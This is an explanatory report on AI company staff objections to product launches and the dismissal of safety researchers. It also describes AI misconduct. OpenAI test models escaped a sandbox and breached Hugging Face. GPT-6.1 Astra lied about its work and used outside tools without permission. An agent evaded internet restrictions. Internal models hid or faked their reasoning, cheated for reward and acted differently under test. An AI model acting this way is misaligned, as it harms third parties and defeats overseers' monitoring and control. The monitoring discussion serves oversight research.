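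In July 2026, months after the emails, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from outside systems. They broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face first reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it over a weekend, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

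In August, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI also admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

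The employees had warned that OpenAI was not watching its models closely enough, and the company then took a week to discover what the models had done. That delay supports their warning better than the breach alone would. The published accounts of their emails do not show that they predicted an escape or an attack on another company.

It is harder to say whether better monitoring would have prevented the breach. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 29 October that it had replayed the events with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That would have given staff plenty of time to stop the test, if someone had acted on the alert. But OpenAI was testing the monitors on an attack it already knew about. The result would mean more if the company also said how many false alarms the monitors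 raise in an ordinary week, since staff soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems, so it is risky to blame the breach on this one email exchange. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who refused to sign its non-disparagement clause, told the Times that the problem was partly specific to OpenAI. He blamed very bad security and sloppy training, but added that the other companies were not much better.

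OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, and acknowledged "a need to move faster". In the statements the Times published, he did not address what executives had told the two employees.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI about the incidents in August. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, he called the company's answers insufficient (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). After the Times report, he and other House Democrats complained in a letter of 29 October that OpenAI's earlier reply had not mentioned the employees' warnings.

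Written warnings could also matter in court. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicted that the Times headline would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued over the agents' conduct. He compared the case to the Ford Pinto, a car notorious for fuel-tank fires. Beyond the headline, a court would need evidence of exactly what the employees asked for and what the executives knew at the time. Even so, a company that has rejected a warning in writing will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

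### How the cases compare

The last column of the table compares the employees' warnings with the harm or faults that came to light later.

| Case | What staff objected to | Why the company went ahead, or its defence | What changed later | Match between warning and later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, 2023 | False and dangerous answers | Competition from ChatGPT; leaders approved a limited experiment | Google promised continued training and stronger guardrails | Unclear; the two main news reports describe no injuries |
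| Microsoft Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Violent and sexualised images, some from innocent requests | Microsoft said Jones's techniques did not bypass its filters | Microsoft blocked some prompts within two days of his public letters | Close; Jones had documented the fault itself |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | A single week for safety tests | A fixed launch date; OpenAI said it did not cut corners | OpenAI promised more time in future | Weak; the Raine lawsuit concerns a different kind of harm from those tests |
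| Meta's AI characters, 2024–26 | Romantic conversations involving minors; no parental off switch | Staff attributed the decision to Zuckerberg; Meta calls this picture inaccurate | Meta suspended teenagers' access | Close; reporters found sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors |
| OpenAI's internal testing, 2026 | Poor monitoring of new models | Release dates | OpenAI built new monitors after the breach | Close on monitoring; no evidence that staff predicted the attack |

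These cases are a biased sample of staff objections. If executives overrule an employee and nothing goes wrong, the employee has little reason to leak the story and newspapers have little reason to print it. Suppose that companies launch 100 products over staff objections and five cause serious harm. If the press learns of four of the harmful launches and five of the others, 44% of the launches it reports will have caused serious harm, compared with 5% of all 100.

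Repeated coverage can also make the evidence for a case look stronger than it is. Futurism, for example, repeated the Post's account of the GPT-4o tests and added its own criticism, but cited no new witnesses. Most of what the public knows about the Bard evaluation comes from two investigations, one by a newspaper and one by a news agency, which may have relied on some of the same people.

To judge whether an objector foresaw the harm that followed a launch, readers need to know what she predicted, preferably from a written record made before the launch. Jones meets this standard best because he named the prompts and anyone could try them. A general complaint that testing was rushed could seem to predict almost any later failure.

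Colleagues can just as easily dismiss a sound warning because no disaster followed. If a tester correctly estimates that a launch has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, there will be no disaster nine times out of ten, and her colleagues may remember her as an alarmist.

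## Have staff objections ever delayed or stopped a launch?

Staff concerns contributed to OpenAI's decisions to hold back two products in 2026. In March the company put a sexually explicit mode for ChatGPT on indefinite hold, and in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. Public accounts don't establish whether employees changed executives' minds in either case.

A staff objection caused a delay only if the company would otherwise have launched on time. It contributed if it added to other reasons for the delay, and it merely came before the delay if the company would have delayed anyway. Outsiders cannot test what would have happened without the objection, but they can look at the timing, the reasons executives gave and what the company did with similar products.

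### ChatGPT's adult mode

Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults. The feature was due in the first quarter of 2026, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. In early March OpenAI postponed it, saying other work had higher priority. Later that month the company confirmed to the Financial Times that the project was on hold indefinitely, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. It had also discussed scrapping the feature, but the indefinite hold is its last reported status.

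Employees had argued that users could form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot and that minors could see sexual material. Some also questioned whether the project fitted OpenAI's mission. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's advisory board on well-being also opposed the feature unanimously, and that one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Investors thought the likely gain was too small to justify the risk.

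The age check did not work well enough either. It mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week, so the check would have let in 12 million if all of them had gone through it. Shrivastava (2026), in *OpenAI's Adult mode for ChatGPT may have been shelved indefinitely*, puts the error rate at around 10%, which would still mean 10 million. Shrivastava also reports that training was difficult because OpenAI had spent years teaching its models to avoid explicit content, and because collections of such material can include illegal images or text.

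OpenAI may also have put adult mode on hold for business reasons. Less than a week earlier, it had scrapped Sora, its video app, and it said it made both decisions to concentrate on other products. Thubron describes a turn towards business customers and away from what the company called "side quests". Since OpenAI was dropping consumer products anyway, it might have dropped adult mode even without staff objections.

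But a change of priorities does not explain why OpenAI also wanted research on emotional attachment, one of the employees' worries. The faulty age check and the staff objections are also linked, because employees who warn that children will get in have a much stronger case when the company's own figures show how many would. The objections probably contributed to the hold, but the available accounts do not show that OpenAI would have launched without them.

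### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, was among those who spoke out against adult mode. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Currency. The company told her it was for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She replied that "the allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

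The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired Beiermeister, a safety VP, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* notes that the Journal's sources for the timing were anonymous. TechSpot reports that the male colleague himself accused her of discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues, who used this case to argue that retaliation is almost impossible to prove, add that Beiermeister had raised child-safety concerns and that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objection.

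That timing is suspicious but not conclusive. An outsider would need to know what the colleague alleged, whether he complained before or after she objected, and who investigated. It would also help to know how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of similar things. Both sides could be partly right, because a colleague may complain in good faith and managers may still punish the accused more harshly for getting in their way.

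Whatever the reason for her dismissal, her objection did not stop adult mode at the time. OpenAI continued the project for more than two months after she left. If her arguments affected the March decision, they did so because other people were making them too.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns researchers had raised during internal testing. The company had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Journal's text, calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release on safety grounds.

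Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done. It was also worse at "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for keeping to what the user has allowed. It would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when using them could be unsafe.

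The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. Jain explained that OpenAI has to balance laziness, where a model gives up at the first obstacle, against overreach, where a model never gives up and may get around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. If more training against overreach makes a model lazier, the company cannot fix overreach as it would an ordinary bug, which may be why it turned to improving future models.

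News agencies described the decision differently. Reuters followed the Journal in writing that OpenAI was scrapping the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, published by CNA), while Beaumont (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that the company was delaying it (*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). In November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back. Inc. Russia took this to mean a delay while developers brought the model up to the company's safety standards.

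The Journal and the Associated Press both credit researchers with raising the concerns. The researchers may have run the required tests and reported poor scores, with managers then applying the rules without argument, or they may have had to persuade managers who wanted to launch. Jain's account fits the first possibility better, since she attributed the decision to test results and mentioned no dispute. None of these reports names an objector or describes an executive who wanted to go ahead.

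OpenAI's testing staff deserve some credit in either version, because someone had to design and run the tests and report bad news a few weeks before a planned launch. The decision also fits the company's promise, made after the sycophancy episode of 2025, to let problems such as deception block a release.

It is hard to judge how strict OpenAI was. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that the Journal's report did not identify the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed badly or narrowly. Comparing it with its predecessor also provides little evidence about whether the predecessor was safe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, more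 likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. It had just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, although it said the agent did not run on GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman had joined other executives in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A launch would have looked odd, but the company also gave up a new product just before its annual developer conference, where it had often launched products. The political setting may have made the decision easier, but it does not explain the poor test results.

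Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, describes Tomek Korbak as one of the more outspoken people at OpenAI about Astra's alignment problems and how hard the model was to monitor. No source connects his warnings with the decision to shelve GPT-6.1, and some of them may have concerned the Astra model already on sale. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues soon afterwards, in a dispute about confidential information that Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes.

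### Delays without a known objector

OpenAI also slowed model development in August 2026, but the evidence that staff influenced the decision is much weaker. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

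The two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring got much of what they wanted only after the breach. Their objection came before the slowdown, but no one has shown that it caused it.

In an older case, from July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed an open-weight model, one that anybody could download and run on their own computers, after already delaying it by a month. No staff member is known to have objected to the launch. Liberal.gr's *Νέα αναβολή για το μοντέλο GPT-5 με εντολή Άλτμαν*, a Greek version of a TechCrunch report, quotes Altman as saying that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas again. He added that OpenAI could not recall the weights once they were out. The company can withdraw a bad update to a chatbot on its own servers within days, as it did in April 2025, so it could reasonably postpone an open-weight model over doubts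 that would not stop an ordinary launch.

Employees may have raised such doubts, but Aidan Clark, the vice president in charge of the model, spoke only of high standards and of wanting a model the company could be proud of. He could have meant safety, quality or both.

### The argument over unreleased models

By November 2026, the debate was no longer only about individual products. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates.

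They disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could still find ways to control the models. Others were not convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new ones. A third option was to keep the strongest models inside the companies, perhaps letting outsiders use them only through narrower products for business, science or mathematics.

Much of the worry was about the tests. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* adds that models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

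If that is right, good test results will not reassure the objectors, because a dangerous model might also pass the tests. Managers could fairly reply that, by that reasoning, no evidence could ever justify a launch. To make progress, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on evidence that a deceptive model could not easily fake.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company said whether its staff were right about the models or credited staff with any change.

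Anthropic has a point about internal use. Mint noted that many of the publicly known incidents involving OpenAI's agents came from models the company never planned to release. An employee who persuades her company to cancel a launch protects the public from the product, but the company may keep running the model internally. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also stresses that internal testing and use carry their own risks.

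It is unclear how many employees share these doubts, because two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, are too few to show what thousands of people think. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers dismissed with Korbak, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development, and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of the staff of all the leading developers. The share who oppose a particular launch could be different, since people can sign the petition without opposing any launch and some who do oppose one may be afraid to sign.

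Outsiders cannot check the claims about the models either. Mills cites mathematical proofs as signs of what the unreleased systems can do, and mathematicians can at least examine a published proof, but there is no comparable evidence about control. Inc. Russia notes that the unreleased models' characteristics remain secret, so nobody can independently assess how dangerous they are.

Politicians responded to the report within hours. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. After Anthropic's stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised not to speed up training and release until the company was confident enough of safety and human control. Staff can quote that promise, but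 executives decide how much confidence is enough. Mills names no model that either company had cancelled because of the debate, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 that month.

### Why successful objections go uncounted

The most successful objections may never become known outside the company. Suppose the head of the product reads the six dangerous answers about paracetamol that the tester reported, stops the chatbot from answering questions about doses, and launches it on schedule. The tester has no reason to call a journalist, and the company has no reason to announce a fault that no customer encountered. Inside the company, the only record may be a closed entry in the bug tracker.

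An overruled employee has far more reason to talk than a satisfied one, which can badly distort the public picture. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose employees make 100 objections. In 60 cases the company fixes the fault and launches on time, in ten it delays the launch, and in 30 it overrules the objector. The press hears of one of the fixes, three of the delays and six of the overruled objections. Readers then see objectors succeed in four cases out of ten, when they actually succeeded in 70 out of 100.

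Companies sometimes publicize small successes when they like the story. The public knows that OpenAI's staff spotted the goblins in GPT-5.5 and that the company suppressed them because OpenAI published an article about it. A company is less likely to write cheerfully about medical advice that could have killed a child.

Staff can influence a launch without objecting to it. A manager who expects the safety team to oppose a feature may never propose it, or may add an age check before anyone asks for one. A count of objections would leave out these cases, even if the records were complete.

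Counts of launches delayed or stopped by staff objections can also be too high. A company under public pressure benefits from announcing that it held back a model because its researchers were worried, since this makes its testing look effective. Employees may sincerely believe that their warning stopped a launch when the lawyers had already stopped it. A delay is also not always a success for the objector, since the company may release the same chatbot a month later without changing anything.

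### What would settle the question

A launch can be delayed for many reasons unrelated to testers' objections. A new law may require changes, the product may cost too much to run, a security team may find a vulnerability, or executives may fear bad publicity. Several reasons often apply at once, and the company can choose which one to give in public. Citing other priorities is less awkward than saying that staff thought the product was dangerous, and probably safer in a lawsuit.

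Dated internal records would be the best way to tell whether an objection delayed a launch or something else did. The relevant records are the objection itself, including the fault it described and the change it asked for, the launch plans from just before and just after it, the papers the decision-makers read, and the reasons they wrote down at the time. If a launch was planned for Tuesday, the objection arrived the Friday before, and the minutes of Monday's meeting give it as the reason for waiting, that is strong evidence that the objection caused the delay. The objector's claim would be much weaker if the date had already slipped twice because of computing costs.

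OpenAI's promised record of the Safety Advisory Group's reviews could help with a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, if the group reviewed it. The record would probably not help with adult mode, because the Preparedness Framework does not cover erotica or emotional attachment.

Even without the records, OpenAI's later decisions could help show why it put adult mode on hold. If the age check was the real obstacle, OpenAI will probably revive the project once the error rate falls far enough. If the company only lacked time, it will probably return to the project when engineers are free. If executives accepted the argument about unhealthy attachment, they will probably wait for the research even after the age check works, and drop the feature if the results are bad.

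## What happens to the people who object?

Employees who object to a launch and keep their jobs seldom make the news. In the publicly known cases, the company has often dismissed the objector and cited another reason. OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026 is the best-documented case. Both sides have given their accounts, but neither has published the evidence that would settle the dispute.

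### Three researchers and a leak inquiry

The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on the "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The group argued that monitoring this reasoning gave people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions, and that companies should preserve it.

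In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new AI designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

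Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt because of a limited inquiry that OpenAI let METR, the outside research organisation, carry out after the Hugging Face breach. Staff disagreed about how much METR should see. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI made him the inquiry's technical contact, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. The two exchanged messages on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

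Wang's main concern was speed. According to the three researchers, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up, and she signed the staff petition calling for it.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see his Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

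When the news came out on 1 October, OpenAI would not yet name the people it had dismissed. Campaigners sided with them that day, as the headline of Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) shows.

### What OpenAI told them, and what it told the public

None of the three received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quotes a post in which he said the complaint was about how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him which messages were the problem. Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets.

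OpenAI gave Wang a separate reason: she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the inbox for her work and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, but it did not. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. By her account, she reported this immediately and did not share the contents.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as Engadget reported. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to make sure people could still monitor its models, and to set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety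 groups.

OpenAI replied within hours in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces in full. The company said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what the breach was. It added that it would continue to be extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, which implies that it did not regard the researchers' conduct as one. It also said it agreed with the letter about keeping models monitorable, and praised the three for being willing to speak up.

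On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter describes the three as "apparent whistleblowers" fired for sharing information with an outside safety group. That description leaves out the main factual dispute, which is whether any of the information was confidential.

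No answer from OpenAI seems to have become public by the start of December. The company had replied to Casar's August letter about security incidents, but he complained that it had not released the logs he asked for, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. He and his colleagues could not force an answer while their party was in the minority. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

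No lawsuit by the three researchers has been reported either. California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' cyberattacks, for unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. The case could bring internal documents about that culture into court, but probably not soon. The state says OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages.

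### What is agreed, disputed and unproven

Both sides accept that the three had argued openly for more safety measures and that the company had valued this. They also agree that Signal played some part in the dismissals. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which may be true but does not show that OpenAI allowed them for this work.

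The researchers and OpenAI disagree about whether anyone mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they never shared anything confidential outside the company. OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI says their safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings.

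Nobody has shown publicly what sensitive information was involved or who received it. There is also no public evidence that Greenblatt or the researchers gave anything to The Information. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to the site, and METR has since hired him. OpenAI's public statements do not accuse the three of being the site's source. No document or witness has emerged to show that an executive wanted the researchers gone because of what they were arguing for. The only public evidence of the alleged motive is their own account of the exit conversations and the order of events.

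### Two earlier cases

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, over his dismissal in a California state court on 9 June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, describes his allegations. Kim joined in 2024 and moved into a leadership position within months. He says Musk expected the company to test its chatbot, Grok, properly for safety, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Ba allegedly fired him without warning in September 2025, just before he was to present to company leaders on AI safety.

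The suit accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law and seeks unspecified damages. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* adds that the engineer's warnings covered discriminatory bias as well as safety. His lawyers argue that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Tying the danger to unlawful acts helps his case because many whistleblower laws protect only reports of unlawful conduct.

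xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no court had tested Kim's claims when he filed them. The date of the presentation could help him if he can show that Ba knew about it and had not already decided to dismiss him. If Ba had made the decision a month earlier over something else, the date would mean little.

Kim sued about nine months after his dismissal, so the lack of a lawsuit by the OpenAI researchers does not show that they won't sue. At the start of December, only two months had passed since their dismissal. A week before Kim filed his suit, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced that he was its new president. He filed days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public. His new post and the timing of the suit gave him a larger audience than most dismissed engineers could expect.

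OpenAI faced a similar accusation in 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it had dismissed. He says the company fired him on a pretext because he had taken security concerns to its board. Mowshowitz covered the dismissal in his newsletter that year (thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*) and stressed that the details were Aschenbrenner's own version. Mowshowitz has since called the claim credible.

Unlike Korbak, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action it fired him for. Mowshowitz thinks this made the company look worse, and that the experience may have influenced how it handled the dismissals in 2026. If so, OpenAI had a reason to say less the second time, whether or not it had a good case. People can check a specific reason and argue about whether it justified a dismissal, which they cannot do with an unspecified breach of trust.

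### Why retaliation looks like ordinary discipline

A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. Someone who raises safety concerns may also break a rule or be accused of something else, as the executive who opposed ChatGPT's adult mode was. Managers may enforce a real rule more eagerly against someone who has annoyed them. To distinguish these possibilities, outsiders usually look at the timing of the dismissal, how the company treated others who did the same thing, whether its stated reasons changed, and what it wrote down at the time.

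The timing of a dismissal is the strongest evidence of retaliation when the employee rarely objects. Suppose an employee objects once in two years, and the company dismisses her on a random day in that period for unrelated reasons. The chance that the dismissal falls in the 30 days after her objection is about 4%, so a dismissal that soon would be suspicious. If she objects every month, any dismissal will come within about a month of an objection, so the timing is not evidence of retaliation.

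Balesni, Korbak and Wang were closer to the second kind of employee. Between July and September they signed a petition, circulated a proposal, argued over METR's access and criticised the industry in public, so a dismissal at almost any time would have come soon after an objection. The dismissals also came about a month after The Information's article and soon after the phone inspections, as one would expect from a real leak inquiry.

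The most useful comparison would be between the three researchers and employees who also discussed work with outsiders in disappearing messages but had nothing to do with safety. If OpenAI only warned those employees, its treatment of the researchers would look like punishment for their views, whereas dismissing them too would make the policy look strict but fair. The facts needed to make this comparison are not public. The security team questioned other people in the inquiry, but the Journal does not report what they had done or whether they kept their jobs.

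A company can enforce a policy consistently and still punish mainly one group, depending on whom it investigates. Suppose 200 employees discuss work in disappearing messages, but investigators inspect only the phones of ten who talk to outside safety researchers. Even if the company dismissed everyone it caught, all of them would have ties to those researchers. By Balesni's account, OpenAI's investigators were looking for chats with Greenblatt. That was reasonable if they suspected him, but his contacts at the company would likely include many of the staff who cared most about outside oversight.

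If an employer changes its explanation for dismissing someone, that can suggest it chose the reason after making the decision. OpenAI's main explanation has stayed much the same. It first said, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". OpenAI also said then that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. The further breach of trust it mentioned on 9 October was therefore not a wholly new accusation, although the company still has not described it.

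OpenAI's explanation is weakest in Wang's case. She says the company dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, but its spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access. These statements could both be true if OpenAI objected to what Wang did with something she read. But the company has not publicly accused her of misusing anything she read, and she says she did nothing with the email except report it.

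Records made before the dismissals would be better evidence than anything the two sides say now. OpenAI says it investigated thoroughly, so it presumably has a file. A report that named the rule each person broke, dated before anyone decided to fire them, would support the company. The file would support the researchers if it contained complaints about their advocacy, or showed that a manager had asked, before the leak, for grounds to dismiss them. Balesni could strengthen his case by publishing OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt, if he has it in writing.

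Because the messages were set to disappear, OpenAI may be unable to prove that any of them contained a company secret, and the researchers may be unable to prove that they were all harmless. An employee who expects a dispute with her employer therefore takes a risk by using disappearing messages, even if she has nothing to hide.

OpenAI says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. But Balesni and Korbak say the company objected to their contact with outside safety groups, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. OpenAI's statement could be true of concerns raised internally even if the company dismissed staff for discussing the same concerns with outside experts. Whether such a dismissal counts as retaliation depends on whether the staff had permission, whether they revealed anything confidential, and whether the law protects that kind of conversation.

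### How much a base rate would help

When evidence about a particular dismissal is thin, it helps to know how often employers retaliate in similar cases. Suppose retaliation explains one in five dismissals of outspoken employees, and employers are twice as likely to give no written reason when they are retaliating. If a company dismisses an outspoken employee without a written reason, the chance that it is retaliating is one in three. If retaliation explained three in five of these dismissals, the chance would be three in four. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the OpenAI case and reach different conclusions because they started with different assumptions about how often employers retaliate.

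Employees in many industries have exposed corporate fraud and later described what happened to them, so their cases can provide a starting estimate of how often objectors face retaliation. That estimate could be misleading for AI companies, because an executive who is hiding fraud may go to prison if an employee talks, and so has a strong motive to get rid of her. An executive who launches a chatbot over a tester's objection is usually making a lawful decision that he can defend in public.

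AI companies also pay safety researchers to find faults and argue about them. OpenAI says it has spirited and highly critical debates every day. If most of those arguments end without punishment, retaliation could be much less common among objectors than among people who report fraud.

The value of AI companies' secrets could distort the comparison in either direction. Some leak inquiries will be genuine, but secrecy also gives managers an easy pretext for acting against an employee who objects, since almost any useful conversation with an outside researcher comes close to something confidential.

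Kim's and Aschenbrenner's cases cannot give a rate either, because they leave out colleagues who objected and were later promoted. To calculate a rate for AI companies, someone would have to start with a list of objections and follow everyone who raised them for a year or two, including those who stayed.

### Have the dismissals frightened other staff?

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. In a letter quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, the three researchers wrote that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Wang wrote that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three, and that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

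All of this comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Public sympathy puts pressure on OpenAI, and saying that colleagues are frightened makes the dismissals look more serious. The researchers may still be accurately reporting what their friends told them, but nobody else can check how many people they spoke to or whether those people were typical. OpenAI has an equally strong interest in saying that debate continues as before.

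Former OpenAI employees who were not part of the dispute have also commented. Pamela Mishkin warned staff at every AI company that they could lose their jobs at any moment and called the dismissals an attempt to undermine the companies' safety commitments. Girish Sastry said OpenAI had a habit of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Both know the company but had left before it dismissed the three, so they could not report from experience how staff had reacted.

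Mowshowitz noticed that current employees had said nothing publicly about the dismissals. They may have been afraid, followed legal advice, respected their former colleagues' privacy, or not known enough to comment. Staff had spoken more openly before. Shortly before his dismissal, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%.

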